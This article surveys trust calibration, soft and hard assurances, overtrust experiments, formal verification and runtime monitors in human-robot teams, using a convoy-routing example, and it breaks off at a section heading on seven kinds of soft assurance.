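# Soft Assurances and Trust Management in Human-Robot Teams

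## Trust and reliance in human-robot teams

A human-robot team is one or more people and one or more physically embodied autonomous machines working on a shared task. Examples include a rescue crew flying a search drone and a convoy whose lead vehicle drives itself. Usually one person, the supervisor, delegates a task to the robot and can monitor it, redirect it or take over. The team's performance depends partly on the robot and partly on whether the supervisor delegates the right tasks at the right times, and trust strongly influences those decisions. Trust management means designing or operating a robot so that people's trust in it reaches and stays at a suitable level. It works largely through soft assurances, the properties and behaviours of a robot that raise or lower its user's trust.

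Supervisors often have little information for judging how far to trust a robot. Robots tend to do dirty, dull and dangerous jobs out of the supervisor's sight. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) point out in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, their survey of ways to influence trust in autonomous systems, that operators will generally not be roboticists or computer scientists. Showing the supervisor everything would not necessarily help, because if the robot is meant to relieve her of complicated reasoning, making her follow all of it gives the work back to her.

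Israelsen and Ahmed avoid this difficulty by treating autonomy as delegation. The supervisor has what they call an intent frame (her goals, plans, constraints and values). She needs to know whether the robot can do the job within that frame, and exactly how it does so matters less. She has to decide how far to trust the robot, much as she would with a human subordinate.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

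Definitions of trust differ mainly in where they place it between belief and action. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See sort the definitions using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs produce attitudes, attitudes produce intentions, and intentions produce behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Israelsen and Ahmed place it slightly further along, as a state in which a person willingly depends on someone or something after considering its competence, integrity and similar characteristics. The working definition here, which is close to theirs, is a person's willingness to depend on the robot, given what she believes about it. On either account, a person needs to trust a robot only if she has something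 to lose when it fails.

Some of that willingness has little to do with the particular robot. Israelsen and Ahmed adapt a typology by McKnight and Chervany, who combined trust research from several disciplines. One component is disposition, a long-term readiness to depend on machines in general, which people develop from childhood. Another is institutional trust, as when a passenger boards a driverless shuttle because she assumes that a regulator has checked it. The remaining components, beliefs about the particular robot and the intention to depend on it, change fastest. A designer can hope to influence beliefs about the robot's competence and predictability, and perhaps the sense that the situation is normal, but can do very little about disposition.

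Reliance is letting the robot do the task. It is one of several trust-related behaviours, which are observable acts that reflect trust. Others include assigning the robot a harder job, accepting its plan, telling it to plan again, and switching off the autonomy to drive by hand. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust because other factors also affect whether an operator relies on automation. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and confidence in her own skill also affect what she does. Taking the controls therefore does not prove that she has stopped trusting the robot.

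Trustworthiness, unlike trust and reliance, is a property of the robot. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for people who test and evaluate AI systems, separates it from trust because trustworthiness concerns the technology, while trust develops in people. A person can rely on a trustworthy robot without trusting it. For example, a supervisor might think a vehicle's planner is poor when it is excellent, but let the vehicle drive anyway because two others need her attention.

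In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms misuse, disuse and abuse, now standard for describing poor reliance on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, and disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Abuse is a bad decision to deploy automation in a given setting. For example, a manager abuses a vehicle by sending it up a mountain track when engineers have tested it only on paved roads, even if the supervisor behaves sensibly afterwards.

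Trust and use form a cycle. The supervisor's trust affects which tasks she delegates and how closely she watches the robot, and the robot's actions and displays then give her new evidence that changes her trust before the next decision. This cycle does not necessarily correct errors in her trust, because the amount of evidence she gets depends on how she uses the robot. A supervisor who stops using a robot after one bad afternoon never sees the weeks of good performance that would have changed her mind. One who trusts the robot completely may stop watching it and miss its failures, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did for a whole day.

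### The road-network example

An example from Israelsen and Ahmed's own work on unmanned vehicles illustrates most of the ideas in this field. An unmanned ground vehicle leads a small convoy carrying an important person through a network of roads. A hostile pursuer is somewhere in the network, and the vehicle has to reach an exit quickly without meeting it. Sensors along the roads can detect the pursuer, but they cover only parts of the network and sometimes give false alarms. A human supervisor watches remotely. She doesn't know in detail how the vehicle works, but she can question its actions, make its decisions more aggressive or more conservative, and pass on what she hears about the pursuer from other sources.

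One way to build the vehicle's route planner starts from a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as "vehicle at junction 4, pursuer at junction 9". The actions available to the vehicle are going straight, turning left, turning right, going back and staying put. The transition probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Transitions are probabilistic because the pursuer moves unpredictably and the vehicle's own motion is uncertain. The reward $R(s,a)$ includes a large gain for reaching the exit, a large loss for capture and a small loss for each minute on the road. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

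A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum in

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the vehicle can expect from state $s$ onward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle gains 100 points for reaching the exit and loses 100 if captured, with no discounting. It also loses one point per minute for the full length of the road it takes, even if captured. A short road takes 2 minutes and gets the vehicle out 80% of the time, while a long road takes 10 minutes and gets it out 95% of the time. The short road is worth 80 − 20 − 2 = 58 points on average and the long one 95 − 5 − 10 = 80, so the planner takes the long road. If the penalty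 rises to five points per minute, which is one way to build an "aggressive" setting, the short road is worth 50 and the long one 40, so the planner takes the short road even though its information has not changed.

In the real problem the vehicle does not know which state it is in, since nobody knows where the pursuer is. The model then becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The planner keeps a belief $b(s)$, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each action $a$ and sensor report $o$:

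$$b'(s')\propto O(o\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

where $O(o\mid s')$ is the chance of that report if the true state is $s'$. The policy now assigns actions to beliefs, and information acquires a value of its own. It can pay the vehicle to drive away from the exit, past a few sensors, to find out where the pursuer is before making a run for it.

The supervisor sees the convoy turn away from the exit. The planner may be gathering information, responding sensibly to a false alarm, or using a map corrupted by a fault, and she can't tell which from a dot on a screen. Even if she knew the policy was optimal, she wouldn't know whether to approve the move. An optimal policy is the best on average among those available, and on a bad road network it may still lose the convoy four times in ten. Her trust is her willingness to leave the route and the sensor estimates to the vehicle when a passenger's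 safety depends on them. She shows how much she trusts it when she approves or rejects a move, or overrides its estimate of where the pursuer is.

### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See judge whether trust is too high or too low by comparing it with what the automation can do. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes different levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. They also describe functional specificity, the extent to which a person trusts particular functions or modes separately. For example, the road-network supervisor's trust is functionally specific if she relies on the route planner but double-checks the sensor estimates.

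A person whose trust is perfectly calibrated on average can still do badly if that trust lacks resolution. Suppose a small drone completes its task 90% of the time in calm air and 50% of the time in wind, and each kind of weather occurs half the time. Its overall success rate is 70%. Its supervisor knows that she succeeds 65% of the time in any weather when she flies it by hand, so she relies on the autonomy whenever she thinks it will beat 65%.

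| What the supervisor believes about the drone | What she does | Team success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% in any weather | always flies by hand | 65% |
| 70% in any weather | always relies | 70% |
| 95% in any weather | always relies | 70% |
| 75% in calm air, 68% in wind | always relies | 70% |
| 80% in calm air, 60% in wind | relies in calm air only | 77.5% |
| 90% in calm air, 50% in wind | relies in calm air only | 77.5% |

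The supervisor who correctly believes "70% overall" gets 70%. The one who can tell the weather conditions apart gets 77.5%, the average of 90% and 65%. In this case, knowing the correct average adds 5 percentage points over never using the drone, and telling the conditions apart adds another 7.5.

The other rows show that the size of an error in belief matters less than which side of 65% the belief falls on. Believing 95% is a gross overestimate but loses no points here, while believing 60% is a smaller error and loses 5 points. The supervisor in the fourth row notices that wind makes things worse, but her trust moves too little to change her decisions. The supervisor in the fifth row also underestimates the effect of wind, but gets every decision right.

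Telling the conditions apart does not require perfect perception. If she misreads the weather on one flight in five, she still gets 73.5%. She would have to misread it on three flights in eight before she did no better than someone who always relies. (Each percentage point of misreading costs her a fifth of a point of success.)

The example is convenient because the supervisor knows what separates the good cases from the bad ones and can feel it herself. The vehicle in the road network may do well when the sensors surround the pursuer's likely routes and badly when they leave gaps, but it looks the same in both cases.

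### People and unreliable robots

In the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, a robot guided each participant to a meeting room and the participant then had a chance to follow it during a staged fire (Robinette, Li and colleagues, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the staging. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the study. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In some runs, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several people, it stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the participant sat in the meeting room with a survey and a magazine article, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the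 participant opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in from another direction, which was marked with exit signs.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, though half of them had watched it perform badly minutes before. The researchers then tried other kinds of failure in smaller exploratory runs. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had entered. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reported that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 used the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 11 followers and all 5 non-followers in the exploratory runs, so obvious errors during the emergency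 did deter some people from following.

The result is striking, but only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. If seeing a failure deterred 15% of people from following the robot, there would still be about a one in eight chance that all 13 followed it. If it deterred 40%, the chance would be less than one in 700. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of past failure in this setting, but not a modest one.

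Earlier work had suggested the opposite. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment that varied how well a robot guided people through a navigation task. After a single failure, trust fell significantly in the next round. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes the setting, a virtual maze that simulated an evacuation and let participants choose whether to use the robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual evacuation with results in between. When a robot offered to lead people all the way to an exit, 75% followed if it had made no earlier mistake and 60% if it had. When a crowd ran the other way, those figures fell to 45% and under 12%.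 When several robots stood at corners and directed people from one to the next, 27% followed without a mistake and 19% with one, and only 2–3% followed when there was a crowd.

People in a smoky corridor may have forgiven robot errors that people at a screen did not for several reasons. The Georgia Tech researchers suspected that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 paper on human-robot interaction, similarly suggests that people in danger shift responsibility onto the robot. A more mundane explanation is that volunteers in a university building assume they will be kept safe, and so do whatever the equipment seems to indicate. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Wagner concedes that it is generally difficult to stage an emergency that convinces people without endangering them, and his laboratory has had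 mixed success in confirming simulation results with physical robots.

People also go along with a robot's risky requests when there is no emergency. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) had a robot ask people to let it into a university dormitory. When it posed as a food delivery robot, 16 of 21 individuals helped it in. Even among those who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups did so. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as an unfounded belief that the robot does not intend to deceive and poses no risk. That definition fits these people badly if they thought of a bomb before opening the door, because they would have suspected the danger and let the robot in anyway.

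Unlike a participant in an evacuation, who makes one choice, a supervisor can repeatedly take the controls and give them back as the robot gets better or worse. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) studied this situation in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, using robot-handling tasks difficult enough to force people to use the autonomy. Each participant went through several scenarios in counterbalanced order, with the period of low reliability placed differently in each. Drops in reliability changed how far people trusted the robot, how often and when they switched autonomy modes, and how they rated their own performance. A regression over robot, personal and scenario factors showed that participants tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a problem for the idea that trust will calibrate itself through experience,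 since calibrated trust has to match the robot's performance.

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) collected trust ratings during runs with four patterns of reliability. A questionnaire at the end of a run cannot show when trust fell, and the last few minutes may influence the answers. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in a slide presentation, *Designing Robots for Humans*, that an early drop in reliability damaged real-time trust differently from a drop in the middle or near the end. Two robots with the same number of failures can thus leave their supervisors with different levels of trust.

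The 2013 experiment also tested feedback about the robot's confidence. According to Yanco, the feedback made no difference to trust, but it helped people divide control better between themselves and the robot. They also switched modes more often and had a heavier workload, so she advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing. According to a report on the wider research project in the grants database Grantome, status feedback can improve trust but also increases the operator's workload. The project covered several studies, so the two accounts need not conflict, though they leave the effect on trust uncertain. The same report found that operators who were less aware of the robot's situation trusted it more, which is a concern for remote supervision.

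### Should designers calibrate trust or behaviour?

Yanco found that behaviour improved while trust stayed the same. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an older paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), for the opposite pattern, in which trust rises without a matching change in behaviour. The paper reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. Participants initially thought the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

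According to Israelsen and Ahmed, giving participants feedback on the system's performance tended to raise their reported trust, but their use of the system did not reflect it. They conclude that designers should calibrate trust-related behaviour and be wary of targeting trust itself. Observers can count behaviour, but trust is harder to measure because it has several dimensions, people rate it inconsistently, and two people may act the same way while feeling different amounts of it. *Trusted Partners*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise calls trust abstract, subjective and difficult to measure.

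Trust and reliance diverged in response to performance feedback, but explaining why the aid might err raised both. Dzindolet and colleagues found that this happened even when the aid did not deserve it. A designer who measured only trust, or only how often people used the aid, would have counted the explanation a success. To see the harm, the designer needs to know how often the aid was right, and therefore when people should have used it.

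With that correction, the case for focusing on behaviour is strong, because whether the convoy gets out depends on what the supervisor does, not on what she would write on a questionnaire. But her beliefs also matter. In the drone example, suppose one supervisor believes the drone succeeds 95% of the time and another correctly believes it succeeds 70% of the time. Both always rely on it and get 70%, so a designer who looks only at behaviour cannot tell them apart. If a better hand controller then raises manual success to 80%, the supervisor with the accurate belief starts flying by hand and gets 80%, while the other keeps relying on the drone and still gets 70%.

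Appropriate behaviour by the supervisor, judged against what the robot and the person can each actually do, seems the right measure of success. Trust and the beliefs behind it are also worth measuring, less as a goal than as a way to predict what the supervisor will do in untested conditions. Robots and their surroundings change often, and a supervisor who behaves appropriately now may hold beliefs that will lead to mistakes after a change.

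## Soft assurances and hard assurances

A hard assurance is structured evidence that a system meets a stated specification, such as the proofs and test records a robot's engineers may have. A soft assurance is anything about the robot that raises or lowers its supervisor's trust. Israelsen and Ahmed use the term "assurance" for both. The supervisor will probably never read the engineers' evidence, and instead forms her beliefs from the robot's displays, movements, appearance and how it performed last time.

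An assurance can lower trust, contrary to the everyday meaning of the word. If the convoy vehicle in the road-network example reports only a 40% chance of reaching the exit, that report is a soft assurance, even though the supervisor will feel less assured after reading it.

Israelsen and Ahmed describe soft assurances in two slightly different ways. When they introduce the term, they apply it to things "meant to" affect trust, so what counts depends on the designer's purpose. Their formal definition covers anything that does affect trust, whether or not anyone intended it. Nobody put rust on the vehicle's door to influence anyone, so it counts only under the formal definition, and only if the supervisor sees it and worries. An alarm that nobody hears counts only under the first description, because it was meant to affect trust but didn't.

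The effect test is more useful, because the supervisor reacts to both rust and alarms. Soft assurances can then be divided by purpose. Designers create explicit assurances to influence trust, while implicit assurances influence it unintentionally. Israelsen and Ahmed illustrate the difference with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Suppose its makers gave it a red camera because the part was cheap, and users found the camera suspicious. The camera would be an implicit assurance. If the makers had chosen red because studies showed that people trust it more than green, the same camera would be an explicit assurance, though users could not tell the difference by looking at it.

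### Where the terms come from

According to Israelsen and Ahmed, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) were perhaps the first to write of "assurance" between a machine and its user, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control, the workshop's subject, as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The road-network supervisor does much the same job.

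Researchers in e-commerce later encountered a similar problem. Online shoppers cannot inspect a distant seller and must judge it by its website. McKnight and Chervany, whose typology of trust Israelsen and Ahmed adapt, used the term "web vendor interventions". Corritore and colleagues used "trust cues" for the properties of a website that influence how far customers trust the seller. A padlock symbol next to the payment form would be an example.

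In 2015, Lillard and colleagues at the University of Colorado formally defined assurance for autonomous systems. *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, a University of Colorado Boulder description of a project led by four of the same researchers, presents assurance as the feedback in the cycle of trust and use, meaning the information the robot returns to the supervisor about its own state.

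Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, widened this definition to cover any property or behaviour that affects trust. That version's introduction does not contrast soft assurances with hard ones. The contrast appears in his 2018 manuscript with Ahmed and remains in the survey they published in 2019.

McKnight and Chervany allowed a vendor's intervention to affect a customer's behaviour directly. Israelsen defines an assurance as working only through trust, and no change in trust can force anyone to act. Under this definition, if the convoy vehicle locked its manual controls, it would change the supervisor's behaviour without giving her an assurance.

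Israelsen and Ahmed also claim that influencing trust is the *only* way to steer users towards appropriate behaviour. That seems too strong, since a lockout, a rule against night missions or a takeover button that is easier to reach also does this. As Lee and See pointed out, workload and effort affect reliance too, and designers can change both.

### What a hard assurance consists of

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property. One common method, model checking, examines every state that the model can reach. Suppose the engineers want the convoy vehicle to warn its supervisor within two steps of losing contact with the road sensors. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, they would write

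$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{contact lost}\rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 2}\,\text{warning}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}_{\le 2}$ means "within two steps". The model checker either establishes that no reachable state breaks the rule or returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends with contact lost and no warning.

Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes such work at the aerospace company Collins. Her team translated a software agent into a form that the model checker nuXmv could process and verified the agent's properties. They then added a function that learns how early a pilot wants to hear about a sensor that may be unreliable, and proved that the extended system also met each requirement. Proofs can therefore cover a component that learns, although a learned warning threshold is far simpler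 than a learned route planner. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for airborne software, sets out how manufacturers can use formal proofs as evidence for certification.

A proof of one property does not establish that a vehicle is safe to use, so engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. It starts from a top-level claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe when leading a convoy on paved roads in daylight". The engineers break this claim into smaller ones: the vehicle detects obstacles, stops in time, and warns the supervisor when it loses its sensors. They support each one with a proof, brake tests or an operating record, and reviewers look for gaps in the argument. UL 4600, a 2020 standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, calls for a safety case but lets manufacturers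 choose the technology.

An assurance case has the same structure but can concern properties other than safety. The Naval Postgraduate School's *T&E of AI and Autonomy* introduces a framework of this type for testing military systems, and warns that engineers can build a system that works as intended but that people cannot interact with as they need to. A case that leaves out the operator can therefore be correct about the machine and still support the wrong conclusion about whether to field it.

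Some controllers are so complex that engineers can prove little about them. Engineers can still limit the risk with a runtime monitor, a simple program that checks the complex controller while it drives. When the vehicle is about to enter a state from which it can no longer be kept safe, the monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup controller. The proof then has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the backup. ASTM F3269 describes this arrangement for aircraft.

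For a ground vehicle, the backup might simply brake. Let $v$ be the vehicle's speed, $a$ the deceleration that its brakes can achieve, and $\delta$ the longest delay before they take hold, including the time between checks. The monitor has to hand over once the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle falls to

$$d = v\,\delta+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 10 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the stopping distance is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. The vehicle stops in time however badly the complex controller behaves, as long as the vehicle detects the obstacle and the brakes perform as assumed.

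If worn tyres on a wet road halve the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, but the monitor still hands over to the backup at 15. The vehicle travels 5 metres before the brakes take hold and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h), even though the monitor and the backup both behave exactly as the engineers proved they would.

Hard assurance is difficult to get for autonomous systems in general. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, explains why formal methods have had limited impact on these systems. They operate in surroundings that are partly unknown and can change unpredictably, and their learned components may pick up unsafe behaviour. Passing control between machine and operator introduces further failures. Engineers also often lack clear requirements to verify.

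CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a problem statement from a robotics consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, is harsher. It says that current methods, such as the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, are inadequate for assuring human-machine teams, and that no method yet connects the properties people want from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify. Davis's proofs do not contradict this, because they start from requirements that were already written. CRUSER is describing the difficulty of an earlier step, turning a goal like "keep the passenger safe" into a list of formulas.

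The University of Colorado Boulder researchers compare this with how society approves human operators. People get licences after fairly sparse tests, partly because testing them in every scenario would cost too much, and partly because society already has some trust in human operators. A driving examiner who has watched a learner handle rain can assume a good deal about how the learner will handle fog. Engineers have much less reason to make such assumptions about a robot's planner, so they need more evidence.

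### How the two kinds differ

| | Hard assurance | Soft assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | Engineers, certifiers and regulators | The supervisor and others who deal with the robot |
| Timing | Mostly before deployment and after each modification, though runtime monitors work during the mission | Mostly during use, and also in training |
| Claim | The system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions | Often none, and otherwise usually something about the present task |
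| Failure | The system breaks the specification while the assumptions hold, or the evidence never supported the claim | The supervisor misses it, or it moves her trust in the wrong direction |

Israelsen and Ahmed play down the difference in audience. They argue that people who work on verified, certified, transparent or explainable systems have the same underlying aim: they want users to trust the system to operate in a certain way and to behave appropriately towards it. Tate (2021) argues nearly the opposite in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. He thinks talk of "trust" makes unrelated problems seem to share a solution, and that one should first ask whose trust a system needs and whether that trust is subjective or objective.

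Tate seems right on this point. A regulator decides over several months whether a type of vehicle may make thousands of journeys, while the supervisor has perhaps twenty seconds to decide whether to approve one left turn. She may have no use for the file that satisfies the regulator, who would need more than the display that helps her decide.

The two kinds also fail differently. A braking proof can be effective even if the supervisor has never heard of it, whereas a soft assurance has to reach a person. Israelsen and Ahmed give the example of an alarm bell in a factory where the workers wear earplugs. The supervisor can also misread an accurate report. If the vehicle reports 90% confidence in its estimate of the pursuer's location, and she takes this to mean that the passenger has a 90% chance of surviving, her trust becomes less well founded even though the number is accurate.

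### Cases near the line

A system by Raman and colleagues (2013), which Israelsen and Ahmed cite, turns a person's English instructions into a formal specification and tries to construct a controller that provably satisfies it. If no such controller exists, the system explains the problem in ordinary language. Someone who told the robot to visit every room and never enter the kitchen would learn that the two instructions conflict. The formal result is a hard assurance, and the explanation that changes the person's mind about the robot is a soft one. A correct proof can still come with a misleading explanation. If the task is impossible only while a certain door is locked, and the explanation leaves out the door, the user will underestimate the robot.

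A vehicle might slow down near obstacles to avoid hitting them. If its supervisor sees it slow and trusts it more, the slowing is also a soft assurance, whether or not the designer intended it as one. Israelsen and Ahmed include behaviour that belongs to the robot's main function among their seven classes of assurance, which the next section describes. If a runtime monitor causes the slowing, the same event is also part of a hard assurance. A very cautious monitor that brakes for shadows may make the vehicle safer but convince its supervisor that the vehicle can't see properly.

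A bare speedometer can work as a soft assurance, even though it makes no claim about how well the vehicle drives. A supervisor who knows the road can compare the reading with the speed she would expect, and trust the vehicle less if it takes a blind bend at 70 km/h. Similarly, participants in an experiment by Muir and Moray supervised a simulated pasteurizer with a consistently unreliable pump, and could intervene if they thought they needed to. The display showed only the pump's flow rate and the level in the tank. From these readings the participants built up their own picture of how the system behaved, and they could learn to trust it despite the bad pump. A supervisor without their training might have learned nothing from the same readings, so whether an instrument works as a soft assurance depends partly on the person reading it.

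Worn tyres and a rusty door panel are both implicit assurances that may put the supervisor off a vehicle, but only the tyres affect its braking distance. If she distrusts the vehicle because of its tyres, she has noticed that an assumption of the braking proof is probably false, but if she distrusts it because of the rust, she may be giving up a good vehicle. Israelsen and Ahmed concede that designers have no general way to tell which implicit assurances will outweigh the explicit ones. They suggest running a training mission and then asking the supervisor to rank the features that affected her trust. An explicit assurance near the top of her list is working. The method takes little effort, but it relies on people knowing what influenced them, and a supervisor may be reluctant to admit that rust affected her judgement.

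A false reassurance is also a soft assurance. If the vehicle calculates a 60% chance of escape but displays 95%, the display qualifies because it raises trust, which is all the definition requires. A true soft assurance can also mislead people, as it did the supervisor who misread the 90%. The term therefore doesn't imply approval. Whether a designer may ever use a false soft assurance is an ethical question about manipulation.

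### Why a proof does not settle the supervisor's decision

Proving things about a robot does not remove the need to manage a supervisor's trust in it, because the proofs are conditional. Topcu and colleagues stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the faults and threats that the engineers considered. Missions can break those assumptions, and the supervisor has to decide during the mission whether to rely on the robot, without being able to read the proof.

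Suppose engineers have proved that the convoy vehicle escapes 90% of the time if the road sensors give false alarms no more often than a certain rate. When false alarms are more frequent, it escapes 40% of the time. The supervisor could instead hold the convoy where it is and wait for an escort, which works 75% of the time. If $p$ is the chance that the assumption about false alarms holds tonight, sending the vehicle is better when

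$$0.9\,p+0.4\,(1-p)>0.75,$$

that is, when $p$ is above 0.7. The proof gives her the 90% but not $p$. If the assumption holds on 80% of missions, a supervisor who always sends the vehicle succeeds 80% of the time. One who can always tell when the assumption has failed, and waits on those nights, succeeds 87% of the time. Those 7 percentage points come entirely from information that is not in the proof.

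When a robot can measure an assumption and has a safe fallback, it should check the assumption itself and respond automatically. If a monitor detects too many false alarms and holds the convoy automatically, the team gets the same 87% without the supervisor having to read anything. For braking, with a good sensor for road grip, an automatic response is better than any display.

Some assumptions are hard to measure, such as the planner's assumption about how the pursuer moves. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a method by Laskey (1991) that could help. It compares the main model with a simple alternative and flags the main model for revision when the data favour the alternative too strongly. Suppose the planner's model gives a sensor a 10% chance of firing in any minute and the alternative gives it 30%. If the sensor fires in three consecutive minutes, the data are $3^3=27$ times as likely under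 the alternative. The method gives a warning only if the alternative fits the unusual data better than the planner's model does, and it needs a few minutes of data to do so. Israelsen and Ahmed also worry about methods that repair a faulty model automatically, because somebody has to decide which constraints to trust, and that requires certifiers and designers to foresee every possible failure.

The fallback can be a bigger problem. A delivery robot can usually stop safely on the pavement, but a convoy may not be safe if it stops in a road network with a pursuer in it. If no automatic response is safe, the monitor has to alert the supervisor. That alert is a soft assurance, and she has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do.

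Training and operating limits are another alternative to soft assurances. Organisations already tell drone crews not to fly above a certain wind speed, which doesn't require the drone to estimate its confidence. Limits work well when the operator can see whether she is within them, but a remote supervisor knows the wind where she is standing, which may differ from the wind at the drone. Training also takes time. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) note in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* that soldiers need only 10 days of training to operate the Raven, a small reconnaissance drone. They worry that operators of such aircraft may not fully understand what the aircraft can do in unusual conditions such as bad weather.

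Tighter limits would reduce the risk but would ground the drone on days when it would have been useful. *T&E of AI and Autonomy* describes the general dilemma as a choice between fielding systems of unknown trustworthiness and doing only what the available evidence can support. Still, training should sometimes be preferred. Confidence feedback increased participants' workload in Desai and colleagues' 2013 experiment, and a team that already knows when its robot fails may be better off without another display.

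The most serious objection to soft assurances is that they can hide the lack of hard ones. A calm voice and a confidence dial cost much less than a safety case, and a buyer may not notice which the manufacturer paid for. In Georgia Tech's staged fire, the "Emergency Guide Robot" label may have reassured participants even though nothing they had seen of the robot justified it. The experiment cannot show how much the label contributed to their trust.

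Including the soft assurance in the safety case is a better remedy than leaving it out, since supervisors who get no explicit assurances rely on implicit ones such as paintwork and smooth movement. If the vehicle reports an "80% chance of escape" to its supervisor, engineers can require it to escape on about 80% of the missions where it reports that figure, and then test whether it does. A hundred missions would estimate the true rate only to within about 8 percentage points either way. Getting within 2.5 points takes about a thousand, so most of them would have to be simulated. Even then, the engineers would have shown only that the number is accurate, and would still need an experiment with supervisors to find out whether it helps them. Designers also have little guidance on making strong evidence useful to the user. Israelsen and Ahmed say it is unclear how a robot can best express that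 engineers have verified it for similar settings.

### Three meanings of "trust management"

Conlon and colleagues write that methods for producing soft assurances collectively aim at "trust management", a phrase they put in quotation marks and credit to Israelsen and Ahmed's 2019 survey. The phrase does not seem to come from there. It appears to be absent from the survey's 2018 manuscript, where the closest wording is a remark that the trust loop between human and machine "cannot be properly managed" without human input. In the abstract and definitions of the published version, Israelsen and Ahmed write of calibrating and influencing trust. Later authors probably gave their idea the label "trust management", which describes it fairly.

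Conlon and colleagues use "trust management" to mean the design of soft assurances in general. The term includes a vehicle that shows every supervisor the same confidence dial, even if the vehicle never collects information about what any of them thinks of it.

Other researchers use "trust management" more narrowly, for a closed loop in which the robot estimates how much a person trusts it, compares the estimate with a target, and acts to close the gap. For example, a vehicle might display its dial only to supervisors who have been overriding it too often. Israelsen and Ahmed proposed that a robot could use people's trust-related behaviour as feedback for planning its assurances, and in 2018 they called the problem nearly unexplored. The closed loop can go wrong in more ways because it needs a model of the person as well as of the task. Accuracy and influence can also conflict, because the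 message that moves the person's trust to the target may not be the most accurate one. In its broad sense, trust management includes both the fixed dial and the closed loop.

In computer security, "trust management" has an older, unrelated meaning. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy introduced the term in *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996) for the problem of deciding whether a request is authorised. A program checks the request and its accompanying digital credentials against a local policy. If the convoy vehicle received a radio command to change route, such a program would check whether the key that signed the command belonged to someone with authority to redirect the convoy. The supervisor's opinion of the vehicle would not affect the result.

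## Seven kinds of soft assurance

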